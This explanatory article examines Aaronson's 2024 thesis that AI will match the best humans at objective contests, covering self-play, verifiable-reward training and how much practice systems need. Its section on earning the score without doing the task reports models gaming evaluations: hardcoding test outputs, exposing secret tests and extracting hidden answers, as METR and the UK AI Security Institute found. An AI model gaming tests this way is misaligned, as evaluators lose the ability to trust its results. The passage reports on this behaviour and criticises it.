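# The Aaronson thesis: will AI match the best humans at every objective contest?

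## What Aaronson claimed and where the claim came from

The Aaronson thesis is a forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) that the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson made in February 2024. He predicted that within years, AI of the kind already in use would match or beat the best humans at every contest (any game, competition or test in which performances can be ranked) that meets three conditions. The contest must have objective rules, so that anyone who applies them to the same performance reaches the same result. It must offer enough examples of play for a system to practise on. It must also not have been designed to tell people and machines apart. Aaronson said explicitly that this leaves out much of what people do.

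Aaronson came to AI from quantum complexity theory (roughly, the study of which problems quantum computers can solve efficiently). When Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast, he was a professor at the University of Texas at Austin and was spending a year at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, working on the theory of AI safety. He was still working there on the side in early 2024, when he spoke at MindFest, a meeting in Florida. He asked what people would still be for if AI kept improving and nothing went badly wrong. He posted the written version, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, on his blog on 12 February 2024.

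### The claim and its logical form

Aaronson's thesis is that it is "only a matter of years" before AI equals or exceeds the best human performance in any contest with "suitably objective rules" for which it can have "suitably many examples of play". He excluded contests built to differentiate humans from machines. He stressed that he meant AI "on the current paradigm", not some future invention.

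Write $O(C)$ for "contest $C$ has objective rules", $E(C)$ for "an AI can get enough examples of play in $C$", and $D(C)$ for "somebody designed $C$ to separate humans from machines". The thesis is then

$$\text{for every } C:\quad O(C) \wedge E(C) \wedge \neg D(C) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{within years, } A(C) \geq H(C)$$

where $A(C)$ is the best result of an AI on the current paradigm, $H(C)$ is the best human result, and the symbols $\wedge$, $\neg$ and $\Rightarrow$ stand for "and", "not" and "implies".

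Since the claim covers every such contest, a single one that met the conditions and that humans kept winning would refute it, while AI victories could support it but not prove it. If a contest fails a condition, the thesis implies nothing about whether AI will win it. AI has to match the strongest people, who are far better than the average expert, though a draw counts as success. The condition on examples concerns what people *could* supply to an AI, so a contest whose games nobody has recorded can still fall under the thesis.

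Aaronson's claim excludes contests built to separate humans from machines. That rules out the mathematician Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In the talk, Aaronson called it the original human-versus-machine game. Excluding it makes sense because the judge is looking for the human, so the best a machine can do is tie.

The other case concerns objective rules. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do, and Aaronson thought at first sight that this conflicted with the thesis. But Penrose bases his argument on people's ability to "just see" that the axioms of set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, never lead to a contradiction. Aaronson did not know how to measure performance at that task, or at actually tasting a strawberry as opposed to describing the taste, because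 an AI can always claim to have done it. If he is right about the task, the two positions would conflict only if this ability affected some score, for instance by letting people prove theorems that machines could not.

Aaronson admitted that the thesis contains "several weasel phrases" but said he would still call it falsifiable. He did not list the phrases, but "suitably" occurs twice, once for the rules and once for the examples, and "a matter of years" is not a specific deadline. Anyone who wants to test the thesis first has to decide what "suitably" requires and how many years to allow. Michael Brunnbauer, a reader of the blog, asked what happens when an AI cannot get enough examples, as in a real war or in most of the messy and slow physical world, and whether people would move the goalposts there next. Aaronson's remaining reservation was that objective contests "might not exhaust what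 we care about", and much of the rest of the talk, including a long passage on what made the Beatles good, is about things outside such contests.

### What "the current paradigm" refers to

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, weighting some more than others, and passes on the result. The weights come from training rather than being set by hand. In training, the network produces an output for an example, a procedure measures how far that output is from the wanted one, and every weight then moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This adjustment is called gradient descent, and a training run repeats it an enormous number of times.

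A large language model is a neural network trained this way on a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next, and then usually trained further to answer questions and carry out instructions. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a score, and its weights shift towards whatever scored higher, so it doesn't need example answers to copy. Researchers compare the finished systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method.

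Aaronson expected these methods in particular to go so far because he was surprised by how few new ideas language models had needed. He said that in 1999, people would have laughed at anyone who claimed that the ideas needed for a machine that converses in English already existed and were basically neural networks and gradient descent. He allowed one exception, a network design called the transformer, but guessed that it only saved a few years. Beyond that, he cited OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever's saying that one needed massive investments in computing power and data, and faith that they would pay off.

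Aaronson based his claim on the progress of OpenAI's models. GPT-2 struggled with primary-school arithmetic. GPT-3.5 could do most of that but struggled with university material, and GPT-4, he thought, could probably pass most undergraduate mathematics and science courses at top universities. He said the biggest differences between the models were in how much computation and data they used. In the comments, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disputed the claim about GPT-4. He expected it to fail any advanced mathematics course that required complex proofs and any science course that required reading diagrams. He also pointed out that a program called SAINT had passed a calculus test from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1962. The SAINT example is a more serious objection than the other two, which concerned one model at one date. SAINT was nowhere near being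 a general mathematician, so passing an exam can mean much less for a machine than for a student. This objection applies less to the thesis than to Aaronson's wider remarks about GPT-4, because the thesis predicts the results of contests and makes no claim about what they reveal about the winner.

Davis also asked what the phrase "current paradigm" covers, and Aaronson answered that he would count hybrids of neural networks and older techniques.

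### The moving goalposts

Aaronson stated the thesis at the end of a complaint about sceptics. He thought people constantly confused the factual question of whether AI will surpass human performance at all tasks with the philosophical question of whether AI will ever truly think. A person can consistently say yes to either and no to the other. In his view, two habits blurred the distinction. One was "Justaism", his name for dismissing a language model as "just a" text predictor or "just a" giant autocomplete, as if that settled what it could do, and the other was moving the goalposts.

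Aaronson described how the goalposts for AI had moved. For decades, people saw chess as the summit of human strategic insight. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and people said that everyone had always known a machine could do that, but that Go was an infinitely deeper game. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. People then said that this was to be expected too, and that the thing to wait for was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly competition for school students. Aaronson had bet Davis $100 that AI would win that medal by 2026. He asked what the next goalpost should be, even supposing the medal took until 2030, and answered with a prediction about all contests at once instead of naming another one.

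Davis replied that this was rewriting history. He said Deep Blue's victory was no great surprise, because progress in computer chess had been fairly gradual, but nobody he knew of was unimpressed by it. When IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, everybody he met from outside the IBM team was astonished. AlphaGo surprised everyone too, and he said nobody had become blasé about any of these results since. Davis thought the open question was what they implied for the future. Aaronson answered that he vividly remembered doctrinaire sceptics who belittled each goalpost as soon as a machine reached it, but he conceded that other sceptics may have been both less surprised and more impressed.

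Neither man offered more than recollection, and others who tell the story Aaronson's way add little firmer evidence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, from November 2025, describes chess as a proxy for thinking that suddenly mattered less once Deep Blue won. It cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter for the view that people redraw the border of "real intelligence" whenever a machine crosses it, to keep humanity distinct. But it also grants that our understanding of intelligence has grown in the meantime, which makes some of the redrawing look respectable. Somebody who believed in 1990 that only a general thinker could play chess at Kasparov's level learned in 1997 that a specialised machine could do it. That person was right to stop treating chess as a sign of general thought, but could not honestly forget having predicted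 that the machine would lose.

The thesis depends on an inference from a few contests that AI has won to all contests of the same kind, which is the inference Davis was asking about. Two games and a medal not yet won are weak evidence for it. The dispute over how the sceptics behaved doesn't affect whether the thesis is true.

Another commenter, Alex Meiburg, added to the list by passing on the memories of a former top-ranked player of Othello, a board game simpler than chess. He told readers to treat the story with caution because it was second-hand. Computers overtook the best Othello players well before 1997. The players were indignant, then accepted it, and then began to train against the programs. By the time Deep Blue played Kasparov, they mostly expected it to win, and after it did, they doubted that humans would stay ahead at Go. In this anecdote, unlike in the story of the moving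 goalposts, people made the inference in advance and were right.

### Earlier versions of the idea

When Aaronson named the thesis after himself, he added in brackets, "or is it someone else's?" The nearest earlier version is his own *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)*, published in 2022. The title borrows a phrase for theology that finds God only in what science has not yet explained. In the poem, humanity retreats into the gaps as machines outperform us on "every goal for which performance can be quantified". Eventually they outrank us in every way anyone can rank us, leaving us only what cannot be ranked.

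A reader then had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, continue the poem, and it produced something consoling about the human spirit. Aaronson was relieved, and replied that the model had missed the irony. He said that if somebody set up a contest in "wondrous human spirit" with observable criteria, we should expect machines to win that eventually too, as at "every other learnable contest". The word "learnable" already sets the same limit as the later clause about examples of play.

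The 2022 version is broader and vaguer than the thesis. It has no time limit beyond "eventually" and is not restricted to existing methods. The machines in the poem also write better Shakespeare than Shakespeare, although Aaronson doubted in his 2024 talk that there is any agreed way to measure this. In the comments, he made a bolder claim about chess and Go, that humans could no longer improve on AI's play. Joseph Conlon replied that human skill still made a difference in correspondence chess, where the rules allow computer help, because a person can sometimes tell which of two disagreeing programs to trust. Aaronson called this "exceedingly interesting and relevant". The 2024 thesis compares AI with the best human performance and does not mention people assisted by AI.

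The poem was aimed partly at people like Aaronson, who had been good at mathematics since childhood and believed nobody could outrank them in it. Three years later, in September 2025, he reported that AI could now help with proofs about quantum complexity classes, his speciality (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-5 gave him wrong answers, but it tried again each time he corrected it until it had something useful, much as a graduate student might. He did not yet trust it to write a whole paper.

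Parts of Aaronson's thesis appeared earlier in other people's work. In April 2016, a month after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Lemire (2016) attributed DeepMind's success to the many examples it could learn from, all of them "clearly and objectively classified", since we know who won each game of Go. Objective results and plenty of examples are two of Aaronson's three conditions. Lemire, however, used them to point out a limit of this kind of learning. He observed that research papers aren't labeled as wins or losses, and that people become intelligent from few examples and few labels.

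The oldest related claim is a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer. In *Probability Theory*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (2003) recalled a 1948 talk at Princeton where someone in the audience objected that a mere machine can't really think. Von Neumann answered that if the questioner would tell him "precisely what it is that a machine cannot do", he could always make a machine that did just that. Jaynes was at the talk, but the book was published fifty-five years later. In his view, the only operations a machine cannot perform are those that we cannot describe in detail or that would take infinitely many steps.

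This resembles Aaronson's claim, since in both cases humans keep an advantage only in what nobody can specify. But on Jaynes's reading, somebody must describe the operation itself step by step, which nobody can do for most human skills. A grandmaster, for example, cannot write out how to find a good move. Aaronson requires only that somebody state what counts as winning, which takes a page for chess, and then supply the practice.

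## How an objective score trains a machine

Once somebody has stated what counts as winning, a computer can use that statement to score millions of performances. Reinforcement learning uses such scores to train a machine. Aaronson's condition that the rules be objective therefore keeps the comparison with humans fair and also provides a way to train the machine that competes with them.

The other way to train a player is to have a network copy good human play. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on training a language model to reason, points out that human examples limit how well a model that imitates them can perform. The thesis requires AI to match or beat the best people, and a score can show that an unfamiliar move is better than the usual one, which a system can't learn by copying alone.

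Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error. The result of a game can't be used this way directly, because a tiny change in one weight usually leaves the player's moves and the result the same. The two algorithms below instead adjust the probability of each move or word, which changes smoothly with the weights.

### Self-play in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started with random weights and no knowledge of each game beyond the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

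At its centre is a neural network with weights $\theta$. A position $s$ goes in, and two outputs come out:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and $v$ is an estimate of how the game will end, from $-1$ for a loss to $+1$ for a win. Neither is useful at the start of training.

Before each move, the program looks ahead by running 800 simulations from the current position, each following a line of play down a tree of continuations. At every branch it favours moves that it has seldom tried, that have a high probability in $\mathbf{p}$, and that have led to positions with a high $v$. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into the record of every move that led there. After the last simulation, the program calculates how often it tried each move from the current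 position, as a proportion of all tries. These proportions form a second list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. It will have tried a move that looks natural but loses a piece four moves later only a few times, so $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is usually a better guide than $\mathbf{p}$.

The program then picks a move at random in proportion to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, plays it, and does the same for the other side. When the game is over, the rules give the result $z$, which is $+1$ for a win, 0 for a draw and $-1$ for a loss. Each position from the game now has a $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and a $z$ attached to it, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, the loss:

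$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ measures how wrong the predicted result was. If the network valued a side's position at 0.2 and that side won, the term is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$. Every position in a game gets the same $z$, even one just after a blunder that the opponent failed to punish. Such accidents average out only over many games.

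The middle term compares the network's immediate move probabilities with those from the search. Suppose there are three legal moves, and the search gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the network gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The term is then about 1.15. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.80, if the network matched the search. Reducing the term therefore trains the network to output immediately the probabilities that the search needed 800 simulations to work out. The last term is the sum of the squared weights times a constant $c$. It discourages extreme weights, which tend to fit chance features of particular games.

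The updated weights go straight into the next games. An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, adopted a new version only after it had won 55% of its games against the old one, but Silver and colleagues dropped that check. The program gets stronger because the search improves on the network, the network learns to reproduce the search, and the next search starts from better estimates. Only the game results tie this process to winning. Without them, the network and the search could converge on wrong estimates.

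Besides supplying a score, the rules let AlphaZero work out which position followed each move and when a game had ended, so they served as a perfect simulator. The rules of the pole vault also give an objective result, but nobody can use them to generate another vault. The thesis therefore needs a separate condition on examples of play.

Silver and colleagues ran the same algorithm on all three games, training a fresh network for each, and within a day each network was stronger than a leading program. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that specialised programs already played chess and shogi well, and credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. A method in which only the rules change between games is better evidence for a thesis about all contests of a certain kind than another specialised program would be.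 But the three games are very similar, since in each of them two players take turns and both can see the whole board.

### Verifiable rewards for language models

A mathematics exam has no opponent, but somebody can check the answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on such checks. Developers had mostly scored a model's answers with a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with an automatic check, which can compare a final answer in mathematics with the known one or run a program on test cases.

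The training program gives the model a problem $x$ and has it write a group of $G$ answers. The answers differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. The checker gives each answer $y_i$ a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

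where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Finally, the weights move a small step in the direction

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

$P_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $y_i$ to problem $x$, and $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$ is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The update therefore makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In practice, developers also limit how much one step can change the model and penalise it for drifting too far from an earlier version.

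*DeepSeekMath* (2024), also from DeepSeek, introduced this comparison within a group. Until then, the usual method needed a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected score against which each answer was compared. Using the group's average instead takes almost no computation.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The two successes get a strong push upwards, the six failures a weaker push downwards, and the eight numbers add up to zero. Other results give other values:

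| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.331 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.433 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.331 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the standard deviation also sets the size of the whole step. The step equals the standard deviation times the difference between the average direction that favours correct answers and the average direction that favours wrong ones. A model therefore learns most from problems it solves about half the time.

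If all eight attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing, even if the checker is perfectly objective. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts will be all right or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 5%, that happens in about two-thirds of groups of eight. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% across the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection. Larger groups help, but hard problems need many more attempts. To get 95% of the signal that unlimited attempts would give, a problem with a 50% success rate needs 11 attempts and one with a 5% success rate needs 69.

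So the tasks have to start easy enough for the model to succeed sometimes, a condition missing from the thesis. Self-play meets it automatically, because a beginner who plays a copy of itself faces another beginner, and any game that isn't drawn has a winner. A beginner who only ever played Kasparov would always lose, like the model that fails eight times out of eight. For language models, people have to find problems of suitable difficulty, and the model must already have some ability from its earlier training on text.

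In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it on problems with checkable answers. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and this training used no worked solutions by people. Over 10,400 training steps, its single-attempt accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to check and revise its work without being shown how. Unlike AlphaZero, it did not start from nothing. DeepSeek noted that the original model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code and could already produce plausible solutions for the training to select from.

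The same project provides evidence on why the rules have to be objective. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because it had found that, over long training, a model learns to score well with them without giving better answers. It did need one to make the final product helpful in conversation, where no mechanical check exists, but used it only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage because longer use risked the same problem. With the same algorithm, DeepSeek could train for over ten thousand steps against a mechanical check.

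### Verifier's law and verifiability

In 2025 two AI researchers drew general rules from this mechanism about what AI will learn to do. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes time to solve but is trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test. People can often make checking easier by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key or a good set of test cases.

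Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He named five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions get graded scores instead of just a pass or fail. He expected that within "the next few years" AI would solve any solvable problem that has all five properties.

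Wei's claim is close to the Aaronson thesis but sets stricter conditions on scoring. A marathon meets Aaronson's condition of objective rules but fails Wei's condition on speed, because each result takes over two hours. Unlike Aaronson, Wei doesn't separately require examples of play. In his view, being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to build a training environment, and a fast checker lets a system generate its own practice.

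Wei also doesn't compare AI with people. His favourite case is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. AlphaEvolve needed to solve that problem only once, whereas a contestant has to do well in a game or exam that is new each time. Because some of these problems have no known solution, Wei has to restrict his forecast to tasks that are "possible to solve". That makes the forecast hard to refute, because if AI keeps failing at a task, somebody could always say that the task has no solution. Aaronson doesn't need the restriction, because he compares AI with the best human performance, which somebody has already achieved.

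Wei supports his law with benchmarks, most of which are easy to verify and had been solved by AI by the time he wrote. But he also remarks that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. If so, the benchmark record contains few hard-to-verify tasks and can't show that AI does worse on them. The mechanism does support the law, particularly because a fast and accurate check allows many useful training steps.

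Andrej Karpathy, one of the founders of OpenAI, made a similar claim in November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He called verifiability the best predictor of whether AI will master a task or a job, and explained it as the extent to which an AI can "practice". The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can begin; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score them. The first two conditions clarify Aaronson's vague phrase "suitably many examples of play". Surgery on a patient can't be reset, for example, and a ten-year investment takes too long to repeat many times. Karpathy's conclusion is weaker than Aaronson's, because he expected a network to work "extremely well" on verifiable tasks but, in that passage, didn't set a deadline or use the best humans as the standard. He was mostly concerned with which kinds of work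 would change first.

A month later, in his review of 2025 (also quoted in Willison, 2025), Karpathy described training on verifiable rewards as the year's major new stage in building language models. Aaronson had remarked in his 2024 talk that GPT-4 seemed smarter than its predecessors even before any reinforcement learning. Karpathy's review suggests that much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning, which Aaronson had set aside in that remark, although it is part of what Aaronson calls the current paradigm.

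### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether training on verifiable rewards gives a language model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Its measure, pass@$k$, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models beat their base models with one attempt but lost to them with many. The base models already sometimes produced the lines of reasoning that the trained models used, and the study concluded that the base model limited what the trained models could do. Distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one, could add new ways of reasoning.

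Training can raise a model's average success rate while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. In a made-up example, a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, so the average success rate on a single attempt goes from 5.5% to 45%. With 500 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A. This outcome is plausible because, with eight attempts per group, 92% of the groups for problem B contain no success. The model learns nothing from those groups, so most of its learning comes from A.

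If this is the cause, then practice in a better order should help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, or practice arranged by difficulty, can take a model beyond its base. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) accepts that the method works where answers are checkable but argues that people should treat gains in "reasoning" as provisional until better controls are in place. It also lists side effects: models become less willing to decline a question, their confidence matches their accuracy less well, and they follow instructions less exactly. The first is unsurprising, since an honest "I don't know" earns zero reward, the same as a wrong guess.

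The 2025 finding is good evidence about how developers trained models at the time, but weaker evidence of a limit on the method. AlphaZero's untrained network gave some probability to every legal move, so it could have produced any of its later brilliant games at random, though the odds were so small that nobody would ever have seen one. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts the untrained version gets. This question matters less for the thesis than it seems, because a model that reliably gives an answer it used to give once in a hundred attempts performs much better in a contest. A ceiling set by the base model would count against the thesis only in contests where even the base model's rare successes fall short of the best humans.

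### What self-play guarantees

AlphaZero practises against itself, but the thesis is about results against people, who may play differently. Mathematics gives a reason to expect the skill to carry over in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every finite game of this type has a value $V$ and a strategy that earns at least $V$ on average against any opponent. If the players take turns at each side, $V$ is zero. A player with this strategy cannot lose on average to anyone, including the best human, which satisfies the thesis because a draw counts as success.

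Self-play can find such a strategy. Let $u(x, y)$ be the average payoff to one player for strategy $x$ against strategy $y$. Suppose two copies of a program play a long series and learn so well that neither could have gained more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ per game by sticking to any single strategy throughout. Write $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the averages of the strategies they used and $\bar{u}$ for the first copy's average payoff. Then

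$$\max_x u(x, \bar{y}) \leq \bar{u} + \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \min_y u(\bar{x}, y) \geq \bar{u} - \varepsilon$$

The maximum on the left is at least $V$, because no opponent can hold a perfect player below $V$. Putting the two together gives

$$\min_y u(\bar{x}, y) \geq V - 2\varepsilon$$

so the averaged strategy comes within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible guarantee against every opponent, although it has only ever faced a copy of the same program.

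The proof applies to the average of all the strategies in the series, not to the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always learns to beat its most recent version cycles endlessly through rock, paper and scissors, and a person who notices can beat each version in turn. AlphaZero generates its games with its latest weights and relies on a neural network's approximations, so the proof does not cover it, and its strong play is an experimental result.

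With three players, the guarantee disappears even in theory. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and if one of them is the odd one out, that player pays a coin to each of the others. Three copies of a program may settle on always showing tails. None of them can gain by changing, so the training ends there. But if one copy then plays against two people who always show heads, it loses two coins a round. No strategy is safe against two opponents who secretly agree to toss a coin each round and both show the result. The third player will be the odd one out half the time and lose an average of one coin a round.

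When interests are mixed, self-play can fall short even with two players. Two copies of a system learning to pass each other on a narrow road do equally well if both keep left or both keep right, so practicing together doesn't teach them which side the people they later meet will keep to. Negotiation has the same problem on a larger scale. A system for such a contest has to learn something about its human opponents, from games with them or from records of their play. Aaronson makes no exception for contests with several players or mixed interests, so for those contests the thesis goes beyond what the theory of self-play supports. AI may still win them, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

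### Earning the score without doing the task

In chess, a high score and a good performance are the same thing, because winning means checkmate. Most verifiable rewards measure performance less exactly. Test cases, for example, are meant to check whether a program works, but code that looks up the expected outputs passes them as well as code that computes them. If a model writes such code during training, it gets the same reward of 1 as a real solution, and the formula for the advantage makes both more probable.

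The clearest figures on such cheating come from a finished model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested it in June 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. From the results, METR estimates the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallowed as cheating. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up.

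METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, but it also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The treatment of cheating alone changed the estimate more than twentyfold. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Judging by other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR stated that the review did not change its conclusions.

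AI models commonly try to cheat, and GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in July 2026 that "every model we have tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat" (quoted in Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*). The models searched the internet for solutions, looked for leaks in the evaluation software or wrote known answers directly into their code.

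The same article describes a benchmark whose scores were unreliable even without such tricks. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, then a standard test of programming, and found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of the problems it examined. For some tasks, all the leading models it tried could also reproduce the original human solution or specific wording from the task description, presumably because these had been in their training data. The scoring was objective in the sense of the thesis, since anyone who ran the tests on a given program would have got the same result, but it didn't reliably measure whether the program was any good.

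Human contests deal with cheating through referees, sealed exam papers and disqualification, which are as much a part of the rules as the scoring. A win that a referee would annul doesn't support the thesis. But a system trained on the score alone practises without referees, so some of what it learns may be useless in a real contest.

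## How many examples are enough

Aaronson's thesis also requires that an AI can get "suitably many examples of play", because a score can train a machine only if there is play to score. He didn't say how many examples are enough, which leaves a lot of room for argument. Most of the programs that beat champions practised far more than any person could in a lifetime, but some recent systems do well at games they have never seen.

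### Where practice comes from

The original AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in 160,000 games that strong players had played on an internet server, and only then played against itself. Records of human games help only if many people have played the contest well and somebody has stored their games in a form that a program can read. The supply is also limited, because developers can't get another million games between masters on demand.

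Self-play removes that limit. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every earlier version of AlphaGo without training on any human games (Google DeepMind, 2026). But self-play needs rules that a computer can run, and, according to another Scientific American article, somebody has to set them before training starts. AlphaZero would fail if its opponent switched to a game it had not trained on.

When running the real contest is slow or expensive, developers need a simulator, a program that imitates it. The simulator has to be fast and accurate about whatever decides the result. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that a system can learn to exploit a simulator's errors, which earns it a high score in the simulator but doesn't help it in the real contest.

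People used to write most simulators by hand. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues had a language model write them instead. They gave the model a game's rules in ordinary language and some recorded play, and it wrote a Python program that computes the result of each move. A search algorithm then used that program to choose moves. This method matched or beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games. The team had invented four of the ten for the study, so the model could not have read about them.

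Developers can also generate the problems themselves. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent games and write them as code, then trained agents on them by self-play. The supply of generated problems is endless, but skill at them may not carry over to anything else. Researchers measure how well skill carries over with Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments that produce new levels on demand. Luo and colleagues explain that it separates systems that have memorised their training levels from those that can play levels they haven't seen.

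### How much the champions practised

Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero played 44 million training games in chess and 21 million in Go. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals at the strategy game StarCraft II in matches announced in January 2019. DeepMind said each competing version had played for up to 200 years. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 that April. OpenAI estimated that it had played for about 45,000 years, by running many games at once over ten months.

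For comparison, take a chess professional who plays ten games a day, every day, for thirty years. That is more than almost anyone manages.

$$10 \times 365 \times 30 = 109{,}500 \text{ games}, \qquad \frac{44{,}000{,}000}{109{,}500} \approx 402$$

AlphaZero played about 400 times as many games as this professional. The table is based on a professional playing five games a day for thirty years in Go, where games take longer, and ten hours a day for ten years in the two video games. The video game total is 36,500 hours, or about 4.2 years of continuous play.

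| System and contest | Practice | A generous human career | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 109,500 games | about 400 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 54,750 games | about 380 |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | up to 200 years | 4.2 years | about 48 |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | 45,000 years | 4.2 years | about 10,800 |

These ratios probably overstate how many examples the contests required. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, or roughly 19 million games. Stockfish was already much stronger than any person, so AlphaZero must have passed the best humans earlier. OpenAI later retrained its Dota program from scratch with about a fifth of the computation, and the new version won over 98% of its games against the old one. Simulated games are easy to produce, and none of these developers had much reason to limit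 how many they used.

The counts also leave out other help that each side had. AlphaZero examined hundreds of continuations before every move, and *Learning to Play* notes that people still had to design its input and output layers for each game. Human professionals have coaches, opening books and several centuries of other people's games to study. AlphaStar had some of the same help because it started from replays of human matches, which may be part of why its ratio is the lowest.

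### Sample efficiency

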